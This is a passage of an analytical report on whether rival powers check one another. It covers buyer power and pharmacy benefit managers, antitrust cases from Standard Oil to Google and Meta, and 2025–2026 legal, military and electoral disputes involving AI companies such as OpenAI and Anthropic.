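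Ellison and Snyder couldn't measure the relative size of hospitals and drugstores, so their comparison of the two is less conclusive than their comparison between drugstores. Still, a British inquiry into groceries found a similar pattern. Large supermarkets got significant discounts on store brands, which many suppliers could make, but not on the suppliers' own brands. If AI hardware works the same way, Google's ability to design its own chips gives it more leverage over Nvidia than the size of its orders does. But Galbraith himself thought that buyers lose their leverage when demand exceeds supply, and a developer that can't get all the chips it wants can't credibly threaten to buy fewer.

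Even when a strong buyer wins a discount, it may not pass the savings on to the public. Alexander cites several studies in which hospitals charged less where a few large health insurers dominated, and others in which patients' premiums rose even though insurers were paying less.

*Do Middlemen Raise Drug Costs?* (Che, 2025) examines one way that negotiated savings can fail to reach patients. American insurers hire companies called pharmacy benefit managers to negotiate rebates from drugmakers. In Che's example, a drug has a list price of $100, the patient pays 10% of it, and the manager wins a $60 rebate for the insurer. The patient pays $10, the insurer pays $30, and the drugmaker receives $40. If the list price doubles and the rebate rises to $160, the manager appears to have negotiated a better deal. The drugmaker still receives $40 and the insurer now pays only $20, but the patient's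 payment rises to $20.

Che then built a model of the market for two branded blood thinners and simulated different rules. Abolishing the managers would make little difference overall, but it would hurt small insurers, which are too weak to bargain for themselves. Requiring insurers to apply the rebates to what patients pay at the pharmacy counter would cut patients' prices by about 25%. According to the model, the bargaining power is therefore worth keeping as long as somebody forces the bargainers to share what they win. These studies measure prices, and measuring how often a strong rival prevents an abuse of political power is much harder. But the studies undermine the general assumption that a powerful party will protect other people when it protects itself.

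### When rivals combine against the public

The parties may also stop fighting. Alexander argues that two monopolists who trade with each other will almost certainly coordinate, because they soon realise that they can both profit by charging the public a monopoly price and dividing the proceeds. They can do this without an agreement, so US antitrust law may not apply. In the pricing example, the producer and the retailer together earn 1,200 when each adds its own margin and 1,600 when they settle on a price of 60.

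Alexander's prediction is probably too confident, since firms often fail to agree on how to divide a gain and her organisation, the American Antitrust Institute, campaigns against exemptions from competition law. Customers in the example also prefer the settlement to the quarrel, because the price falls from 80 to 60, though they lose any chance of paying 20. Galbraith himself described combinations of this kind, such as builders who allied with unions and local politicians to protect prices and wages. His theory also implied that a strong union would share in its employer's monopoly profits, which come from customers.

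Madison wanted to keep interests from combining against everyone else by increasing their number. He argued that a large republic contains so many groups that a majority could seldom unite around an unjust purpose, whereas in a state as small as Rhode Island one faction could easily oppress the rest. His argument applies to combinations that need a majority of the whole society, but a cartel needs only the few firms that matter in its market. The United States has about five leading AI developers, so the AI frontier resembles Rhode Island more than the large republic.

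Cartels can also break down from within. Snyder showed in a 1998 model that suppliers find it harder to keep prices high together when one customer is very large, because a supplier that secretly undercuts the others wins an enormous order. To keep one another from cheating, they have to agree on a lower price for that customer. A big buyer therefore threatens a cartel of sellers, but everyone else benefits only if the buyer passes the lower price on.

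The public can avoid that dependence if it bargains for itself. Consumers are usually too scattered to do so, but Alexander acknowledges an exception when the federal government acts on their behalf. Che simulated a version of this in which Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, negotiates drug prices directly and the rebates disappear. Of the policies Che compared, this produced the largest gain to society, at $7 per person per year, compared with $6 from passing rebates on at the pharmacy counter. A government with that much bargaining power is itself a concentration of power, and Madison and Olson would both want its leaders to face rivals who could replace them.

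## What does antitrust history show about rivalry among giants?

Antitrust law lets a company that is losing to a much larger rival seek the state's help. In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting competitors out, but allows it to gain one by making a better product. For more than a century, the government has used this law against some of the country's most powerful companies, often after their competitors complained. The outcomes of these cases help show whether rivals protecting themselves can also end a company's dominance, and how long that takes.

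### Standard Oil

Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, traces Standard Oil's rise from about 4% of the American petroleum industry to 90% during the 1870s. Railroads gave the company secret discounts. They also planned to pay a few favoured refiners a kickback on the oil that competitors shipped. The plan collapsed within months, but by then John D. Rockefeller, who ran Standard Oil, had used the threat of it to buy out the other refiners in Cleveland. Customers did well in that decade because the price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10. Anger at the company came from ruined competitors and from people who feared its political influence.

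Their fear had some basis. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued over an illegal trust through which Standard Oil's owners controlled many companies. Marcus Hanna, a Republican party boss, warned Watson by letter that such a lawsuit was "a great mistake" for someone in line for promotion. Watson persisted and won in 1892. Standard Oil dissolved the trust but kept its monopoly. It moved its legal home to New Jersey, where the law let it own the same companies in a different form.

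Competitors also helped prepare the federal case. The journalist Ida Tarbell turned public opinion against Standard Oil with a series of articles. Her brother, the treasurer of a rival, Pure Oil, supplied inside information and checked the text, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. The institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the courts decided the case wrongly. The federal government sued in November 1906, according to the Department of Justice's case record, *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of N. J*. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve the company, which became 34 companies.

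Standard Oil was already losing market share before its 1911 break-up. Crandall and Winston (2003), in *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare*, report that its share of refining capacity fell from 82% in 1899 to 64% in 1911 because new oilfields had opened and well-funded competitors such as Gulf had entered. The share continued this trend after the break-up, falling to 50% by 1920. Crandall and Winston also found no statistically significant change in crude oil prices after the break-up, but their test used only 29 yearly observations and didn't cover the prices of the products households bought.

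After the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, its owners received shares in all the new companies, so Rockefeller kept control. The Cato Institute puts his fortune at about $300 million at the time of the ruling and more than $900 million by the end of 1913.

Texas's antitrust and corporation laws may have mattered more than the 1911 ruling that broke up Standard Oil. *The Petroleum Industry in Transition* (1980) attributes part of the growth of Gulf and the Texas Company to these laws, which limited what Standard could do in the Texas fields discovered after 1901. The article calls the benefit largely accidental rather than the result of a grand plan by Texas officials. The new oil made competitors possible, and the laws kept Standard from taking them over as it had taken over the refiners of Cleveland.

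### Two cases against AT&T

AT&T's telephone network, the Bell System, was harder to bypass than an oil company. In 1949 it controlled most American telephone lines, and its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. The government sued that January to separate Western Electric from the rest of the system. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for radar and weapons work, successfully lobbied to keep the company whole. In a settlement of January 1956, AT&T agreed to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. AT&T had itself suggested patent licensing as a concession.

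Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on the free patents. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so the study counted citations to Bell's patents in other companies' new patents. It matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1949. The two groups were then cited at similar rates until 1954. From 1955, when people in the industry could have known that free licensing was coming, Bell's patents were cited more often. The gap closed around 1960, as the patents began to expire.

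Over the first five years, citations to the Bell patents rose 17% relative to the comparison group. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, and about 6% among large, old companies. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, credited the lawsuit with letting the commercial semiconductor industry "really get started".

But Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation within telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so an inventor could use Bell's technology for free and still have no way to reach customers.

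Competitors complained about these refusals throughout the 1960s and early 1970s, and in November 1974 the government sued again. The Defense Department again pressed for a settlement, as did others in the Reagan administration, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, still insisted on a break-up. In January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the separation took effect two years later.

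This time telecommunications did change. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) compared patenting before and after the break-up in fields where Bell had been active and in similar fields where it had not. Patents in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, though its output of top inventions didn't, and other companies more than made up for the decline. Those companies also tried a wider range of technical approaches.

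A patent isn't the same as a useful product, and much else changed in the early 1980s. But Watzinger and Schnitzer found that research spending also jumped, and that changes in patent law or regulation were unlikely to explain the result. They also report that oil-related patents rose 14.9% after the Standard Oil break-up. That estimate is less convincing, because they identified oil-related fields from patents filed in the 1930s, which could favour fields that happened to grow, and because car ownership was booming just after 1911.

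The two AT&T results are consistent. Free patents helped inventors in every market except the one where AT&T controlled access to customers, and innovation in that market increased once AT&T lost that control. Faster innovation was an obvious benefit in telephones, but in AI it could also mean more racing.

### Netscape and Sun against Microsoft

The Microsoft case shows how much a government may need rivals to explain what a dominant company is doing. In the mid-1990s Microsoft's Windows ran more than 90% of personal computers. Netscape sold the leading web browser, and Sun Microsystems had created the programming language Java. Software written for either product could run on any computer, so if enough programmers wrote for them, customers would no longer need Windows.

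Microsoft responded by giving away its own browser, building it into Windows and pressing computer makers and internet providers not to promote Netscape's. Netscape's lawyers sent the Justice Department a long complaint in 1996. The department and a group of states sued in May 1998, and Netscape's chief executive, James Barksdale, was their first witness. James Gosling, who had created Java at Sun, also testified. Both had an obvious interest in the result, but the government could support much of their testimony with Microsoft's own e-mails.

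In June 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the break-up order. The case ended in November 2002 with milder terms that required Microsoft to give competitors technical information and let computer makers promote other browsers. Court-ordered break-ups were already rare. *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) found only four or five in cases against a single company that hadn't reached its position through mergers or conspiracy. Crandall was consulting for Microsoft at the time.

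None of this saved Netscape, which had agreed to sell itself to AOL before the trial was over. Microsoft paid AOL $750 million in 2003 to settle a lawsuit brought on Netscape's behalf. In 2004 it paid Sun almost $2 billion, partly for patents and licences, and Sun said the agreement gave it what it had sought from a European antitrust case. A payment was evidently enough to end Sun's interest in restraining Microsoft. The European Commission, which had fined Microsoft only days before, could not be paid to stop, which is one reason to want a public enforcer that can carry on after the complainant has settled.

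### How companies use antitrust against better competitors

Complaints from rivals can also do harm. The economists William Baumol and Janusz Ordover argued in *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition* (1985) that companies often go to court to escape competition. American law makes this tempting because a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses, and the line between aggressive competition and illegal exclusion is vague. Even a weak lawsuit can frighten an efficient company into raising its prices or dropping a new product. Crandall and Winston suspect that such caution may be the greatest harm antitrust law does, though nobody has measured it.

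Baumol and Ordover pointed out that when a company complains about a merger between two of its rivals, this may be a sign that the merger is good for customers. If the merger would let the rivals raise prices, the company could raise its own too, so it has little reason to object. If the merger would make them more efficient, the company would lose customers, so it complains. Chrysler, for example, went to court in 1984 to stop a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota.

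The argument is weaker when a dominant company controls access to customers. A competitor loses sales whether the leader makes a better product or locks it out, so a court can't tell from the complaint alone which has happened. The best evidence is what customers do once they can choose. The Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58% in 1986, when they were independent. Western Electric would have kept most of those orders if its equipment had been better value all along, so AT&T's competitors, though self-interested, appear to have been right.

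AI companies now appear in antitrust cases both as witnesses and as potential beneficiaries. When the government asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, an OpenAI executive testified that OpenAI would be interested in buying it. OpenAI had also asked Google for access to search data, and Google had refused. The testimony was useful evidence of how hard it is to build a rival search product, though OpenAI stood to receive the assets.

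### Google, Meta and markets that change during a lawsuit

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $26 billion for this placement in 2021. Microsoft, which the department had sued in 1998, was now one of the aggrieved competitors, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about how hard it was to win users from Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law.

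A remedies hearing followed in April 2025, at which the government sought what CBS News' *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today* (2025) called "sweeping penalties". OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, two years after the lawsuit began, and by the time of the hearing tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions that they might once have typed into Google.

In the September 2025 ruling, Judge Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. Chatbots hadn't replaced search engines, but he thought their developers had a better chance against Google than almost any search company in decades, because they had the money and the technology. He therefore saw less need for drastic measures and refused to make Google sell Chrome. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because companies such as Apple and Mozilla depended on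 the payments.

Generative AI also led Mehta to broaden the order in one respect. The order bars Google from signing exclusive contracts for its Gemini assistant, as it does for search, to keep Google from carrying its old advantage into the new market. AI companies can also qualify for the search data that Google has to share. Mehta was in effect relying on competition among AI developers to finish reducing Google's power. If that competition also causes racing, a check on Google's power depends in part on that racing.

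Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Without a ban, the states argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it competed on the merits. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing about how to carry out the order Mehta issued more than a year ago (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

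Meta benefited even more from a changing market. The FTC sued it in December 2020, alleging that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to eliminate future competitors. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg rejected that definition in November 2025 because people mostly turned to TikTok and YouTube when they couldn't use Facebook or Instagram, and because Meta had spent heavily to copy TikTok's short videos. He held that the FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly now, not just when it bought the two companies, and found that the FTC had not proved this.

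The FTC is asking an appeals court to revive the case. Meta answers that friends' posts make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Meta chooses what its feeds show, so these figures partly reflect its own decisions. Boasberg's evidence about where users went doesn't have that weakness.

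The ruling is reasonable if the purpose of antitrust law is to fix markets that are broken today. But it gives a dominant company a reason to drag out a lawsuit, since a new competitor may appear before the verdict. Nobody will compensate users for any harm Meta's purchases caused them before TikTok arrived.

In September 2026 another judge declined to break up Google's advertising technology business but ordered Google to open it to competitors. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, US agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company. Private rivals can still build on a partial win. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Gannett, the Daily Mail and other publishers are using the government's victory in their own lawsuits against Google and opposing Google's request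 for a delay.

### New entrants or courts?

| Case | Lawsuit filed | Main result | Time taken | Outside competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard Oil** | November 1906 | Break-up, May 1911 | 4.5 years | New oilfields, Gulf, the Texas Company |
| **AT&T, patents** | January 1949 | Free patents, January 1956 | 7 years | Very little |
| **AT&T, break-up** | November 1974 | Break-up agreed, January 1982 | 7 years, then 2 to carry out | Some, but dependent on AT&T's local lines |
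| **Microsoft** | May 1998 | Limits on conduct, November 2002 | 4.5 years | The web, then smartphones |
| **Google search** | October 2020 | Data sharing and limits on contracts, September 2025 | 5 years, appeals pending | AI chatbots |
| **Meta** | December 2020 | Meta won, November 2025 | 5 years, appeal pending | TikTok and YouTube |

New entrants probably did more than courts to erode the positions of Standard Oil, Microsoft and Meta. AT&T is the clear exception, because its competitors could reach customers only through its local lines, and decades of regulation hadn't solved that problem. It is too early to tell for Google search. New entrants seem to be enough to weaken a leader when they can bypass whatever it controls, as oil companies did in Texas and phone makers did with Windows, but when they can't, somebody has to force the leader to give them access.

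The courts may also have helped the entrants. Google grew while Microsoft was under legal supervision, and a freer Microsoft might have used its browser to steer people away from Google's search engine. This is plausible but can't be tested. Several successful entrants were also powerful or had powerful backers. TikTok belongs to ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, and OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft. The new entrants that people expect to keep AI power dispersed may therefore be powerful enough to cause concern themselves.

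Courts are slow by the standards of AI. Leads among AI models now rarely last much more than three months, so even a lawsuit of four and a half years could outlast about eighteen of them. Melugin (2021), in *Antitrust's Greatest Misses*, notes that the government pursued IBM for 13 years before dropping the case as "without merit". Melugin's employer opposes most antitrust enforcement, but the judges in the Microsoft appeal were also concerned that the market had changed before they could rule. A court can act within weeks to stop a merger or a contract if the plaintiff shows that it is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, but such orders are a poor tool for deciding how to restructure an industry.

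The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because a company can lose first place on a test and keep its customers. A court could still find a lasting market position to examine, particularly in cloud computing or chips, where positions change more slowly than among models.

### A leader that nobody can challenge

In all of these cases, the dominant company could still be challenged. Standard Oil couldn't stop people from finding oil, and AT&T obeyed the order to divide itself. The cases therefore offer little guidance about an AI developer whose lead keeps growing because its models do so much of the research on their successors. After five years of this, new competitors might never catch up, and a court might have no useful remedy left.

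Such a developer might not have broken the law. Lamoreaux explains that the Supreme Court ruled against Standard Oil in 1911 because it had set out to exclude others from the trade, and that its size alone would not have been illegal. A company that pulled far ahead by building better AI, without blocking anyone, could have a strong defence under the Sherman Act just when its power was most alarming.

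The old cases are more useful as evidence of how powerful companies protect themselves from the state. Standard Oil gave $250,000 to help defeat a presidential candidate in 1896, and it escaped Ohio's order by changing its legal form. AT&T avoided a breakup in 1956 largely because the military needed its laboratories. A frontier developer whose models had become essential to national defence could expect the same kind of help. The Defense Department's second attempt to protect AT&T failed in part because Baxter refused to yield, and another official might have settled.

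## Have media companies, AI companies and governments restrained one another so far?

The legal and political fights around AI companies are more recent than the antitrust cases, and some have no result yet. But by December 2026, enough had led to a ruling, a settlement or an election to show what each side could force the other to do, and whether anyone else benefited.

### Copyright owners against AI companies

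Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it under copyright. When copyright owners sue in the United States, developers defend the training as fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors, including whether the copier used the work for a new purpose and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

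The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen similar cases were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to settle the fair-use question without a trial. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6 and had not ruled by mid-November.

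The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). US law normally sets a minimum of $750 per work, so OpenAI and Microsoft would owe at least $8.1 billion if the publishers won on every work and the court counted each one separately. OpenAI accuses the Times of pursuing "an undeserved payday". The Times's original complaint also asked the court to order the destruction of models built from its articles, which would restrain OpenAI far more than a payment.

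The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, telling Stein that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The department may simply read the law that way, but the administration also wants American AI to beat China's, which gives it a reason to favour that reading. People who worry about concentrated power are split. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, filed a brief for the publishers, while Public Knowledge, a consumer group that also favours strong antitrust enforcement, filed one for OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation thinks that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

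Book authors have won money from Anthropic. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued the company in 2024. The following summer, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate websites. In July 2026, another judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement, which pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of them. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) gives November 15 as the latest expected date for the first payments.

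Anthropic had good reason to settle, because a jury could have awarded anything from about $360 million to about $72 billion. The upper figure assumes the maximum damages of $150,000 per work, which apply if the infringement was deliberate. The settlement roughly equaled Anthropic's revenue for the quarter in which it agreed to pay, but a year later the company was taking in that much every eight days.

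Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models and can train new ones on books it buys. Because the two sides settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it. The judge rejected class members' objections that the payout was too small and that the lawyers were taking too much of it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). Still, hundreds of thousands of scattered copyright owners bargained as a group and got paid, which is close to what Galbraith meant by countervailing power.

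The film studios' case is at an earlier stage. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image-generation start-up, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. Сизов (2026) reports in *Midjourney* that the studios' lead lawyer said they only wanted to stop the company copying their films and programmes, not to close it. Midjourney pleads fair use. It has also demanded records of how the studios use AI themselves, arguing that they may be privately doing what they are suing it for.

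In September 2026 the court approved an agreement that gives the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and video Midjourney used to train its models from version 4 to version 8. A named person has to swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Outsiders rarely see this much of a developer's training data. But Midjourney must give it only to the studios' lawyers and experts, so the public may learn little unless the case goes to trial.

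Disney is willing to allow AI clips of its characters. In December 2025, while suing to stop Midjourney from generating Disney characters, it agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let people use more than 200 of its characters in OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The deal collapsed in March 2026 when OpenAI decided to shut Sora down.

### Do the lawsuits restrain the large developers or protect them?

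Thomson Reuters is the only copyright owner to have won a lasting rule so far, and it won against a small start-up, Ross Intelligence. Ross had developed a legal search tool using material derived from the summaries of legal points in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory in September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

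Ross had shut down in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, so its defeat protected an established company from a newcomer that had already closed. The court also stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

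If Stein rules for the publishers, developers will probably buy more licences like the one Amazon bought from the Times in 2025. A large developer can spread the cost of a licence over far more revenue than a start-up can. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose the licences needed to train a good model cost $100 million a year. Anthropic would spend about 0.15% of its revenue on them, at its summer 2026 rate, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would have to spend all of it. The ruling would then cost OpenAI money but also make it harder for new companies to challenge it.

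That outcome isn't inevitable, because copyright owners can charge small developers less or ask for a share of their revenue. Universal Music, for example, settled with the music start-up Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license songs to it. A victory for OpenAI would remove the licensing problem for start-ups, but outsiders would lose one of their few ways to make the largest developers negotiate.

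Copyright suits have so far changed what developers pay and where they get the books they train on. No court has ordered a frontier developer to withdraw a model or stop training one. Copyright owners are still suing, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight new AI copyright suits that month.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In its dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Anthropic tried to restrain a government. The company had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still forbade them to use its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude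 Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new wording on February 24, and Anthropic refused on the second day.

Hegseth then declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on March 6 the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. The label was more serious for Anthropic than losing the department as a customer, because it also affected the department's contractors. Lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

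Each side had a serious argument. The department didn't want a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Anthropic thought that current models were too unreliable to choose whom to kill, and that the law didn't yet account for how much AI could reveal about people from data the government can lawfully buy.

The courts have disagreed. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for taking a public stand. But on September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. The 180 days had run out three weeks earlier, so even a victory would have come late. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals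 court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was weighing its options.

Within hours of Hegseth's deadline, a rival, OpenAI, had announced that it would supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics replied that the wording still let the department do anything lawful, and OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms a few days later.

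Competition is supposed to protect customers by giving them alternatives, but here it let a customer, the most powerful military in the world, escape a restriction meant to protect other people. Anthropic kept its own model out of uses it thought dangerous, but it couldn't keep the department from finding another. Anthropic could afford to refuse because its revenue was growing so fast. A developer that depended on military contracts probably couldn't have refused.

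The dispute showed the public what the department wanted and may have made the terms of OpenAI's agreement somewhat better for the public, but it produced no law on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Its most lasting result is a precedent that strengthens the government in disputes with suppliers. People who fear that companies will dictate to elected governments could reasonably welcome that precedent, but the military still largely decides what it may do with AI.

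### Musk and the other company disputes

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and later started a competitor, xAI, now called SpaceXAI. He sued OpenAI for $150 billion, alleging that it had abandoned its original mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case exposed some of OpenAI's history, including private notes in which Greg Brockman, now its president, had considered turning it into a for-profit company.

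The attorneys general of Delaware and California got more from OpenAI than Musk did. They oversee charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy them before it could change its structure. In October 2025 they let the change go ahead on the conditions that the nonprofit keep the power to appoint the company's board and that its safety committee be able to stop the release of a model. Musk's complaints may have drawn attention to the issue, but unlike Musk, the attorneys general could block the plan without proving that it had harmed them personally, and they weren't building a competing model.

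Musk's companies brought two other cases against OpenAI. A judge dismissed the first in June 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take its trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). The second was an antitrust suit against OpenAI and Apple over the use of ChatGPT on iPhones, and Musk's side later settled with Apple alone. The judge in that case refused to let OpenAI see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Apple, if it had been shutting out other chatbots, agreed to stop.

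AI leaders have also competed for public approval. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should, in many cases, hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said humans should stay in charge. Amodei told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

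Three of the people best placed to hand power to AI have now publicly opposed doing so, and critics can quote them if they change course. But they gave up almost nothing by saying it. None of them accepted a limit that a court or customer could enforce, and each had a commercial interest in looking more trustworthy than the others.

### State laws, election money and the charge of regulatory capture

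Binding safety rules for American AI companies come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

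Parts of the industry want Congress to pre-empt these laws by replacing them with a single federal rule that states can't exceed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a long ban on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and the industry turned to the 2026 elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, set out to block state rules and punish the lawmakers behind them.

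AI companies' money went to both sides. Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts election spending by pro-industry groups at $27.9 million, and by groups worried about safety or hostile to the industry at $44.4 million.

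The industry's money achieved little. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of what AI and cryptocurrency groups spent in competitive races went to candidates who lost. The groups claim success based on races their candidates were always going to win. Their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, also failed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats did well across the country, so some of the defeated Republicans would have lost anyway. Local votes on data centres are harder to explain that way, because 40 of 41 went against the industry.

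*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a backlash from both parties had forced the pro-industry groups to change tactics before the vote. Voters were already angry, and the rival groups had to compete for their support, so one group of companies checking another was not the main restraint. Money from the rival companies probably helped by assuring candidates that someone would defend them if they supported regulation.

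Opponents of state laws often accuse leading developers of regulatory capture, or bending rules to serve the companies those rules are supposed to restrain. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it spares smaller companies.

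The texts of the laws support Anthropic's side on this point. The strictest duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they pose little threat to a start-up that rents a model or trains a small one. The charge is stronger against future rules, such as a licence that every developer would need before training, because a rich company could get one more easily than a newcomer.

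Companies can also capture rules by pushing for weak versions that suit them, even when they sincerely want regulation. In October 2026 Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have overridden some state laws, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

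### Public rules and private deals

| Dispute | Latest state | Who gained | Lasting public rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Times and others v. OpenAI** | Fair-use ruling pending | Nobody yet | Not yet |
| **Authors v. Anthropic** | $1.5 billion settlement approved, July 2026 | Authors and publishers | No |
| **Studios v. Midjourney** | Exchanging evidence | Nobody yet | Not yet |
| **Thomson Reuters v. Ross** | Upheld on appeal, September 2026 | Thomson Reuters | Yes |
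| **Pentagon v. Anthropic** | Exclusion upheld, September 2026 | The Pentagon and rival suppliers | Yes |
| **Musk v. OpenAI** | Jury rejected the suit, May 2026 | OpenAI | No |
| **SpaceXAI v. Apple** | Secret settlement, 2026 | The two companies | No |
| **State AI laws** | In force or due by January 2027 | People exposed to AI risks | Yes, unless Congress overrides them |

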